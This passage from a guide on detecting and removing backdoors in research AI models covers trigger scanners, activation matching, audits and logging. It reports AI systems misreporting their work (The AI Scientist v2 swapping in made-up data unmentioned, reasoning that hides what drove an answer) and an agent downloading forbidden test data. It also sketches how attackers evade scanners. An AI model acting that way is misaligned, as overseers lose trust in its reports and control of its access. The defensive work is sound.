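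Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest totals. For backdoors with a fixed reply, it tries each candidate with 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. The answers should differ, so a candidate that makes them all alike has probably set off a backdoor. For backdoors that produce insecure code, the scanner flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the rate of insecure code.

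The team tested 47 poisoned models. The scanner found 36 of the 41 (87.8%) that wrote a fixed reply and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. In the cases it missed, the trigger either did not appear in the list of recurring strings or did not reach the final ten.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the trigger exactly. It detected backdoors in two Llama models using strings that looked almost nothing like the real trigger but set off the fixed reply every time. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could bring out the harmful behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond more selectively.

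Memorisation may be weaker in realistic attacks. Half of the examples in the fixed-reply training set were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorise the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried a version of the leaking step on their own models, and it ranked no trigger word higher than 2,950th. If an attacker plants a backdoor by editing the weights directly, there are no poisoned examples to leak.

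The last step also depends on knowing roughly what kind of misbehaviour to expect, although the paper says the scanner needs no such knowledge. The team used one test for fixed replies and another for code. A laboratory knows which conclusions matter to it, so it could write its own test, such as one that checks whether any candidate reverses the order of A and B.

### When the trigger is a topic

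Some backdoors respond to a subject, however the user words the question, so there is no particular string to recover. The false idea about aromaticity in *Thought-Transfer* is an example.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for the part of a model's behaviour that ordinary prompts don't teach. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's. The prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the trained copy learns how the suspect normally behaves but not what it hides. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and measure how much they disagree on each prompt $x$:

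$$s(x)=\sum_l\left(1-\frac{\langle h_l^{r}(x),\,h_l^{s}(x)\rangle}{\|h_l^{r}(x)\|\,\|h_l^{s}(x)\|}\right)$$

Here $h_l^{r}$ and $h_l^{s}$ are the activations of the trained copy and the suspect at layer $l$. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, so the score is zero if they point the same way in every layer.

One of their backdoors responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Prompts that contained this trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Prompts that came close to the trigger but did not set off the backdoor scored 3.7 standard deviations above. Because of that smaller rise, an investigator who asked only about related subjects could still see which topic to look into.

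The team ranked 518 groups of prompts by score and measured how close the most relevant groups came to the top, on a scale where 1 is a perfect order. The ranking scored 0.776 for the Harry Potter backdoor, compared with 0.181 for a random order. For a backdoor that required both a claim to work for the federal government and a question about policy, it scored 0.618, compared with 0.306. The method did less well on a model with a fixed-string trigger (0.396 compared with 0.166), the type that Microsoft's scanner handles best. When the team tried that scanner on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak signs of memorisation.

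Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the test prompts without being told about any backdoor. However, the researchers asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. This may have made the results look better than they otherwise would have.

If the 10,000 ordinary prompts contain little chemistry, a laboratory's chemistry model will disagree with the copy on most chemistry questions even if it has no backdoor. Adding chemistry prompts would fix this, but if some of them touch on the trigger topic, the copy may learn the backdoor too, and the two models would no longer disagree on that topic.

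A topic trigger is difficult to find even when the investigator already knows the hidden behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues could work backwards from the behaviour to the trigger for toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings. *ToxScreen* and some other scanners add individual tokens to ordinary prompts and look for large changes in the answer. When Petrowitsch and colleagues tried a sweep of this kind, it ranked a trigger word near the top for only one of their six models. The sweep failed on both topic triggers, probably because adding one word to an unrelated question doesn't change the question's subject.

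### Learning from labelled models

Researchers can train a classifier to distinguish clean models from tampered ones if they have enough examples of both. A simple classifier multiplies each of a model's weights, or each number in a summary of them, by a learned number, adds up the results and flags the model as tampered with if the total is above a threshold. Much of this work grew out of TrojAI, a US government research programme that set detection challenges using collections of labelled models.

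Some of TrojAI's clean models were trained on data containing a trigger that did not change the correct label. Petrowitsch and colleagues took the idea for their controls from these models. Without such controls, a classifier might learn to recognise unusual training data and appear to be detecting backdoors.

This approach needs many labelled models, which makes it expensive for one laboratory. The laboratory would probably have to make clean and tampered copies of the model it uses, and it could include only the kinds of tampering it had thought of. The approach suits a model repository better because a repository checks many models built on the same few bases.

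### How likely a flagged model is to be tampered with

Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is a small number. By the calculation used earlier for the provenance audit, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is

$$1-0.05^{1/13}\approx 0.206$$

or about 21%.

Suppose a repository scans 1,000 models and 10 of them have a backdoor. At the measured detection rate of 87.8%, the scanner would flag about nine of the 10. At a false-alarm rate of 20.6%, it would also flag about 204 of the 990 clean ones. Only about 4% of the flagged models would have a backdoor. In general, if a share $\pi$ of models is tampered with, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, the chance that a flagged model is tampered with is

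$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

| True false-alarm rate | Clean models flagged, out of 990 | Chance that a flagged model is tampered with |
|---|---|---|
| 20.6% | 204 | 4% |
| 5% | 50 | 15% |
| 1% | 10 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 90% |

All four rates are consistent with the test result. The true rate may well be near the bottom of the table, but showing that it is below 1% would require testing about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

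Unlike a method that only gives a score, the scanner reports the candidate trigger, so an investigator can test the string on new prompts. If the string reliably makes the model rank B above A, and has no such effect on the base model, that is much stronger evidence than the scanner's flag alone.

In this example, if the scanner doesn't flag a model, the chance that the model has a backdoor falls from 1% to between 0.12% and 0.16%, depending on the false-alarm rate. These figures apply only to backdoors like the ones in the test. A clean scan might be almost no evidence against a backdoor triggered by a topic.

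### Attackers who anticipate the method

Every method in this section looks for a particular kind of trace, and an attacker who knows which one can try to avoid leaving it. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested this by training the whale model to leave less trace on ordinary text. Diff Mining's rank for the whale words fell from 1 to 8,582, while $\Delta W$J++ still ranked a whale word first. The researchers also tested changes that kept the hidden behaviour but altered where or how the weights stored it. With these changes, Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first, but the rank from $\Delta W$J++ fell to 101 in one case and 261 in another.

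The researchers sensibly recommend using both kinds of method, but they didn't test a model designed to evade both at once. Haselhorst and colleagues tried one natural way to evade activation matching and report that it couldn't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor, though a more inventive attacker might do better. Egler and colleagues failed to distract their own auditing agent with irrelevant training examples but think a more sophisticated attacker could.

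Detection also has a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. They gave two constructions, each for investigators with a different level of access.

An attacker can hide a backdoor from an investigator who can only query the model by adding a hidden check for a digital signature. The model behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature made with the attacker's secret key. The investigator would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor, and cryptographers believe such forgery is infeasible. This method works for any model, but someone who could read the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

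The construction that hides a change even from investigators with the weights and training data works only for certain simple models, whose training begins by drawing random numbers. The attacker draws these numbers from a secretly altered distribution, then trains the model as usual. To distinguish the altered numbers from normal ones, an investigator would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve.

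The proofs assume that these problems are hard, that the investigator has limited computing power and that the attacker controls how the model is built. The method for hiding a backdoor even from someone with the weights does not cover large language models trained in the usual way. A typical poisoned research AI may therefore still be detectable, but the proofs do imply that no efficient test can be guaranteed to find every backdoor, so a laboratory can't treat a clean result as proof that a model has none.

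### Removing a backdoor

More training often fails to remove a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoors survived several kinds of safety training. One kind, training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, made the backdoor harder to detect.

Some newer methods remove an unknown backdoor by first adding a known one. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues planted their own backdoors in a tampered model and found that its internal representations of the old and new backdoors moved close together. They then fine-tuned the model to give normal answers again, aiming to remove both. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) also relies on mechanisms that different backdoors share.

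*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger. This could be especially useful because the hidden behaviour is much easier to remove when the trigger is known, as it was in the 250-document study.

An investigator can also switch off the part of the model responsible for a hidden change, if they can find it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into separate features. Some features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch. Disabling other features suppressed the switch. An investigator who disabled only the features that responded most clearly to the trigger could therefore leave the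 backdoor working.

In experiments like these, researchers plant the original backdoor themselves, so they can use its trigger to check whether the removal worked. A laboratory with a suspect model usually can't do this. If its tests found no misbehaviour before the treatment, finding none afterwards doesn't show that anything has changed. The treatment may also alter the model's honest answers, which the laboratory would then have to test again.

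Going back to a trusted model is therefore usually safer if the laboratory has a copy that predates the tampering and can verify that copy with a hash or signature. If the tampering came from a supplier's adapter, the laboratory can delete the adapter and keep the base model. If it came from poisoned fine-tuning data, the laboratory can fine-tune the base model again, but it has to find and remove the poisoned examples first or it will reintroduce the backdoor.

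Returning to an earlier model doesn't help if the base model was tampered with, and the laboratory may not know when the tampering began. It could switch to an unrelated model from another publisher, but it would have to repeat its fine-tuning and tests. Trying to remove the hidden change makes more sense when no clean version exists, when the laboratory knows the trigger, or when it needs to keep a model running for work where a wrong answer would do little harm. For a decision as expensive as choosing between compounds A and B, the laboratory should rerun the ranking on the trusted model, even if the treated model now puts A first.

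## Testing a research AI's behaviour and tracing its conclusions

A scientist who uses a hosted research AI usually can't access its weights, and so can't run scanners that need them. The scientist can still question the system, compare its answers with another model's and keep a record of how it reached each conclusion.

### Questions with known answers

The simplest test is a question whose answer the chemist already knows. The chemist could make up results for two imaginary compounds, one clearly better on every measure, and ask the agent to rank them. A model can't have memorised the answer to an invented question. For the same reason, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested automated research systems on a made-up task about strings of coloured shapes.

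The laboratory should base its questions on its own decisions and keep the questions private, so that a supplier can't train a model to pass. General exams are a poor substitute, since the poisoned models in the NIH study did about as well on them as clean ones.

A wrong answer is weak evidence of tampering, because models that have not been tampered with often judge evidence badly too. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models up to 16 related experimental results and asked how likely a biological hypothesis was to be true. Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 would rate the true one higher about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6-Sol about 74%. But their stated probabilities were not significantly more accurate than answering 50% every time. A laboratory therefore needs a baseline for comparison,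 such as the system's own score from last month or the score of a trusted model.

### Comparing a hosted model with a reference

If the hosted model is open, the laboratory can compare its answers with those of a verified copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) treats this as a statistical test of whether the two behave identically. The test could expose fine-tuning, prompt injection or a complete replacement of the model. But an honest provider can also fail it, because the provider may add a system prompt, penalise repetition or adjust the temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

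TokenRhythm Technologies tries to allow for this in *API-TAIL* (2026), a method for detecting a provider that secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model. The verified copy reads each answer and calculates how surprising it is:

$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprise at token $t$ (minus the logarithm of its probability), and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of the surprise at that point under the copy's predictions. Honest settings tend to shift the scores of all the answers together, so the method first picks the temperature that brings their total closest to zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3, and flags the service if there are more than honest settings would normally produce.

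Across 26 apparently honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a cheaper model wrote 10% of the answers, an audit of 200 requests caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The audit never caught it in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, hosted on its developer's own platform. A model with one edited association probably resembles the original even more closely than an earlier release does, so this kind of test is better at detecting a different model than a bias towards compound B.

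### Paraphrases and irrelevant details

To look for a particular bias, the chemist can change a detail that shouldn't matter and see whether the AI's conclusion changes. The detail might be the wording, the sponsor named at the top of a study, or the name of the compound.

Even harmless changes have some effect. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked a small Llama model whether the statistician RA Fisher was great. It answered yes 87.0% of the time, and 94.8% of the time when full stops were added to his initials. With enough runs, almost any two wordings will differ significantly on an ordinary statistical test.

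Their solution is to ask the question in several equivalent ways first. If the model says yes at rates $\hat p_1,\dots,\hat p_m$ for the equivalent wordings and $\hat p'$ for the altered question, the test statistic is

$$T=\min_j|\hat p_j-\hat p'|$$

which is the distance from the altered question to the nearest harmless wording. Only a distance above a chosen threshold counts as a real change. If harmless wordings put A first in 78%, 84% and 91% of runs, a new sponsor's name that produces 88% is unremarkable, while one that produces 55% needs an explanation.

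The order of the options also matters. Luo and colleagues found that one automated research system, which had to pick four test datasets from a list of 20, chose the first four in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice. Igoe and colleagues found that the order of the evidence also affected models' judgements. A paired test should therefore randomise which compound comes first.

Names need even more care, because an untampered model may respond to them for good or bad reasons. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) attached real drug endings to invented stems, and models often treated the results as real drugs, taking "dimicillin" for an antibiotic, for example. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) offered three models a choice of ten skincare products that differed only in brand name, one real and nine invented, and no model ever recommended an invented brand. A preference for compound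 B's name could likewise come from ordinary training.

### A paired test with compounds A and B

Suppose the chemist writes two short data summaries. The strong one describes a compound that works at a low dose and rarely harms the liver, and the weak one describes a compound that does worse on both. The chemist names the strong compound A and the weak one B in half of the runs, and swaps the names in the other half. The chemist also randomises the order of the summaries, and turns off search and memory so that the agent sees nothing else.

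The chemist uses ten wordings of the question and runs both versions 20 times with each wording, for 400 runs in all. The table shows invented results for how often the agent ranked the strong compound first.

| Wording | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong compound named A | 18 | 13 | 19 | 14 | 17 | 12 | 19 | 17 | 16 | 19 | 164 of 200 |
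| Strong compound named B | 19 | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 19 | 19 | 18 | 20 | 18 | 190 of 200 |
| Difference | 1 | 7 | −1 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 26 |

The agent chose the strong compound 82% of the time under the name A and 95% under the name B, a difference of 13 percentage points. Treating all 400 runs as independent would give a standard error of 3.1 points and a 95% interval of about 7 to 19 points. But the effect depends heavily on the wording, and 20 runs of one wording say little about the next. It is safer to treat the ten differences as the data. Their mean is 2.6 runs out of 20 and their standard deviation is 3.06, so the standard error of the mean is

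$$\frac{3.06}{\sqrt{10}}=0.97$$

runs out of 20, or 4.8 points. With ten wordings, the 95% interval is 2.26 standard errors either side of the mean, which is about 2 to 24 points. Random variation is therefore an unlikely explanation for the whole difference, but its size is very uncertain.

The chemist then repeats the test on a trusted reference model. Suppose that model also favours the name B, by 3 points with a standard error of 4. The gap between the models is 10 points, and its standard error is $\sqrt{4.8^2+4^2}$, or about 6.3. A gap of 1.6 standard errors could easily be chance. Using 40 wordings instead of ten would roughly halve the standard error, and a gap that stayed at 10 points would be very hard to dismiss as chance.

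Swapping names is also less reliable if A and B are well-known compounds, because a model trained on genuine papers about B's liver toxicity could reasonably discount a summary that calls B safe. Changing the sponsor avoids this problem, because the data still belongs to the right compound. Testing invented names as well would show whether the agent responds to B specifically or to any familiar name.

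### Why benchmarks miss rare triggers

A paired test works when the tester has some idea what to change. An ordinary benchmark can reveal a backdoor only if its questions happen to contain the trigger. If each test input independently activates the backdoor with probability $p$, the chance of activating it at least once in $n$ tests is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

because $(1-p)^n$ is the chance that every test misses. For $p=1/1{,}000$, a benchmark of 1,000 questions has a 63% chance of activating the backdoor. Raising the chance to 95% takes 2,995 questions. For a trigger ten times rarer, it takes 29,956.

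Testers can activate a backdoor without noticing it. One wrong answer in 1,000 lowers a benchmark score by a tenth of a percentage point, which looks like ordinary error. If a reviewer recognises only half of the activations, the probability of detection per test falls to $p/2$ and the required number of tests doubles to 5,990. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, so 3,000 rewordings of the same ten questions would provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent tests.

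A larger problem is that $p$ describes the test questions, not the laboratory's work. Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest a chemical identifier as a possible trigger in a model that automates laboratory work. If the identifier belongs to an unpublished compound, it appears in no public benchmark. Then $p$ is zero, and $1-(1-0)^n$ is zero for any $n$, so no number of benchmark questions would reveal the trigger, even if the identifier appears in every request the chemist makes.

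The laboratory can improve its chances of finding a trigger by testing on its own material, such as past requests, project names, compound codes and documents from its usual databases. This brings $p$ closer to how often the trigger occurs in real use. These tests still miss a trigger that hasn't yet appeared, such as the name of next year's project, so the laboratory also needs a way to investigate a bad conclusion after the AI has reached it.

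### What to record

Investigators can't reconstruct a run from its final report, so the harness should save the following for every run, in a store that the agent and its ordinary users can't edit.

| What to save | What investigators can find out from it |
|---|---|
| Model version, adapters, settings and file hashes | Whether the same system produced the March and June rankings |
| System prompt, request and memory notes, in full | Whether an instruction changed the scoring |
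| Every retrieved file, with its address, date and hash | What the agent read, even if the page has since changed |
| Code, software versions and random seeds | Whether the calculation can be repeated |
| Tool calls and what each tool returned | Whether a search or database left out evidence |
| Intermediate results, including rejected ones | Where B first moved ahead of A |
| Human approvals and corrections | Who changed the course of the work |

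A complete list of events may still be hard to use. Yin, Du and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory argue in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) that the record should also treat each scientific claim as an object with its own identifier. For example, the claim "A damages the liver in 30% of rats" would link to the exact table and value behind it, and to the result of any later check. The log is append-only, so people can add entries but not change old ones. If someone disproves the claim, the original stays and a new entry marks it as contradicted.

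The Argonne team also distinguishes a claim's origin from the evidence for it. A sentence can come from an earlier draft without being supported by the data it mentions. This is a proposal for how to keep records, and the team does not report whether it helps people find errors.

Claims linked to evidence can still be wrong. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a research system that keeps such links. An audit of three tasks found that between 3.6% and 16.7% of the system's claims didn't match their sources, code or experiments. Three other systems had higher rates in every comparison.

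### Finding flaws in papers and in logs

The best-known test of whether such records help comes from Luo and colleagues, a Carnegie Mellon team that includes two of the researchers behind *Distributed Denial of Science*. They studied two open systems that carry out machine-learning research from idea to paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, and looked for four flaws:

- choosing test datasets that flatter the method
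- letting test data leak into training
- misusing measures of success
- running many experiments and reporting the one with the best test result

For each flaw, the team assembled 200 cases, half with the flaw and half without. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check for the flaw, giving it either the finished paper alone or the paper with its run logs and code.

| Flaw | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Flaws found with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
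|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87.0% | 42.0% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 22.0% |
| Misused measures | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76.0% | 29.0% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67.0% | 27.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

The auditor did about as well as chance when it had only the paper. It did much better when it also had the logs and code, especially at finding leaked test data, which shows up in the code that divides the dataset. The 30% false-alarm rate would still be a serious burden. If 50 of 1,000 projects had a flaw, the auditor would flag about 39 of them, along with 285 sound projects.

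Many of these flaws arose from the systems' own behaviour, and no attacker planted any of them. For flaws that were rare or absent, such as leaked test data, the researchers altered existing projects and changed the logs to match, so the logs accurately recorded what had happened. An attacker who could edit the logs would hide the change, and the experiment doesn't measure how well an auditor would do in that case.

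Newer models do better with a well-organised record. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) took 50 claims from each of three research systems and altered 25 of each 50 to exaggerate the results. It scored auditors by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if an auditor finds most of the altered claims and raises few false alarms. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.965 when given the full record of the paper's own system and 0.268 when given only the report. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.667, so the report alone was close to useless.

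The same auditor did less well on the other two systems' records. In one case, the report no longer included a warning that the system had used the same data both to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this because the evidence, though in the record, was scattered across separate experiments. Even if a laboratory saved everything in the table above, its auditors could miss an omission for the same reason.

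Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper. The four who had only the paper and code found an average of 0.25 errors each, while the four who also had the full record and an AI auditor found an average of 3.5. However, the groups were tiny and the team was testing its own system.

### What written reasoning reveals

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a log can include it. This reasoning would be very useful evidence if it reliably showed what had led to the answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a note that the answer is C, and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint when it changes the model's choice. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites an earlier study in which reasoning models disclosed their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. Other studies it covers found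 that reasoning models disclosed such influences more reliably than ordinary models, but far from perfectly.

In an example closer to the chemist's work, Mo and colleagues found that models often relied mainly on the ending of a drug's name to interpret the drug, though their answers rarely mentioned this.

Silence in the reasoning is therefore weak evidence that nothing improper influenced the ranking. Suppose the chemist thinks there is a 50% chance that a sponsor's name put B first, and that the reasoning would mention the name in 20% of such cases and never otherwise. If the reasoning doesn't mention it, the chance falls only to

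$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times1}\approx 0.44$$

or 44%. The numbers are only illustrative, because the 20% comes from hints and not from manipulated research AIs.

Reasoning is more useful as a source of leads. If the agent writes that ease of manufacture counts double, the chemist can look for that rule in the system prompt. A stronger test is to alter the reasoning and let the model continue from there. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* does this by inserting errors, and finds that the reasoning's effect on the answer depends on how difficult the task is. If the chemist changes A's damage rate from 30% to 3% in the written reasoning and the agent still ranks B first for the same stated reason, that reason probably didn't decide the ranking.

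### When replication helps

Running the same agent again mostly reveals random variation, because every run uses the same weights and instructions. A second agent is a better check only where it differs from the first. Two chemistry models built on the same tampered base model can share its backdoor. Two models from different companies may have trained on the same poisoned dataset, or may retrieve the same forged paper. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, the same false datasets misled agents from three companies, and a reader who didn't know the data were false could have taken the agents' results for three independent confirmations.

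In the earlier calculation, a study with a 10% chance of forgery multiplied the odds that A is more harmful by 4.8. Ten agents that analyse the same data correctly don't raise that figure. A second study with its own data and a separate 10% chance of forgery raises it to about 23.

Separate publications aren't always separate studies either. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that language models give too much weight to repeated reports of one clinical trial, even when they recognise that the reports share a source. In one test case, on the drug dupilumab, the researchers used trial registration numbers to tell whether reports came from the same trial. A chemist can also check whether papers report the same study before counting them.

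| What the chemist repeats | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent on the same files | Random variation | Any manipulation |
| An unrelated model on the same files | A bias in the first model or its instructions | Forged files, or poison in both models' training data |
| The same agent on independently collected data | A forged source | Altered weights or instructions |
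| A new laboratory measurement, analysed by a person | A fault in the agent or in the earlier data | Errors in the new experiment |

A new measurement is the strongest test because the attacker would have to interfere with the experiment itself. The experiment needs enough animals to detect a real difference. If compound A actually damages the liver in 5% of rats and compound B in 20%, the laboratory needs about 75 rats per compound for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A repeat with ten rats per compound could easily find no difference, which would neither confirm nor refute the agent's ranking.

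### Following a suspicious ranking to its cause

Suppose the agent ranked A first in March and ranks B first in June, although the chemist knows of no new evidence. To preserve the record, someone outside the team first copies the logs, prompts, memory, retrieved files, adapters and model files, calculates their hashes and stores the copies where the usual accounts can't change them. This should happen before anyone restarts the server, because a restart would erase a change made only to the weights in memory. If the model is hosted, the laboratory asks the provider to keep its own logs and the exact version of the model.

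The next step is to repeat the run with the saved files and no new searches, since a web page may have changed. If B comes first in only 28 of 50 repeats, the June ranking may have been close to random, but if it comes first in 46, there is a stable effect to explain.

The laboratory then replaces one component at a time with a trusted version and leaves everything else unchanged. In this invented example, the June system includes a supplier's adapter, and the trusted version is an adapter that the laboratory trained on verified data.

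| What the laboratory replaces | B first, out of 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46 |
| System prompt | 45 |
| Memory | 47 |
| Harness | 46 |
| Adapter | 5 |
| Retrieved documents | 6 |
| Everything | 4 |

Replacing either the adapter or the documents puts A back in first place, so the effect needs both. A backdoor in the adapter would produce this result if one of the documents contained the trigger. The laboratory can find that document by removing half of them, checking whether A returns to first place, and repeating the test on the half responsible. If only one of 40 documents is responsible, this takes at most six rounds. The laboratory can then delete parts of the document until a single phrase remains, and add that phrase to unrelated documents to see whether B moves up again.

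Replacing one component at a time fails if two causes can each produce the result alone. If a line in the system prompt and a forged dataset would each put B first, replacing only one of them leaves B first. The laboratory should therefore also start with trusted versions of everything and add the June components one at a time. That would reveal both of these causes but would miss the backdoor, which needs the adapter and the document together.

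When the manipulation came through retrieved documents and there is no trigger phrase, the laboratory has to examine the analysis itself. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) separates three checks: whether the code is right, whether the reported result follows from the code, and whether the data is sound. The forged rat-liver table would pass the first two. To check the data, the laboratory can compare the file with the original and run the five-part provenance audit.

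These steps locate the cause but don't show whether it was tampering or error. Automated research systems can produce alarming results without an attacker. Luo and colleagues randomly corrupted 20% of the labels in one dataset, so no valid method should have scored much above 80%. The AI Scientist v2 twice reported 100%. It tended to replace the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, and sometimes didn't mention this in its papers.

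The suspicious phrase in the example could have an innocent explanation. If it names a project that really did choose B, the supplier may have trained the adapter on that project's genuine records. To decide, investigators need to know who made the change, whether they were authorised to make it and what they told others about it. A file that doesn't match its approved hash, a missing approval or records altered only for A would each suggest tampering. B's maker stood to gain, which is a reason to look further but proves little, because an honest mistake can also benefit someone.

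Queen and colleagues report that an AI auditor, while examining an earlier run, found that their research agent had downloaded test data it had been told to avoid, and identified the round in which this happened. The team restored the version saved at the end of the fifth round, blocked the relevant web addresses and repeated the work from the sixth round. Later audits found no further use of the test data. Without the saved versions, the team might have had to start over.

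The last step is to find other results with the same problem. The laboratory searches its records for every run that used the adapter, checking the adapter's hash as well as its name. It then looks for everything built on those runs, including reports, memory notes and new training data. Yin and colleagues designed their record partly for this purpose, since an ordinary list of events doesn't show that a later draft reused an invalid result. The laboratory checks runs that contain the trigger phrase first, followed by any that led to spending, experiments on animals or publication. It should mark the affected results as unreliable without deleting them, rerun them with trusted components and tell anyone outside the laboratory who received them.
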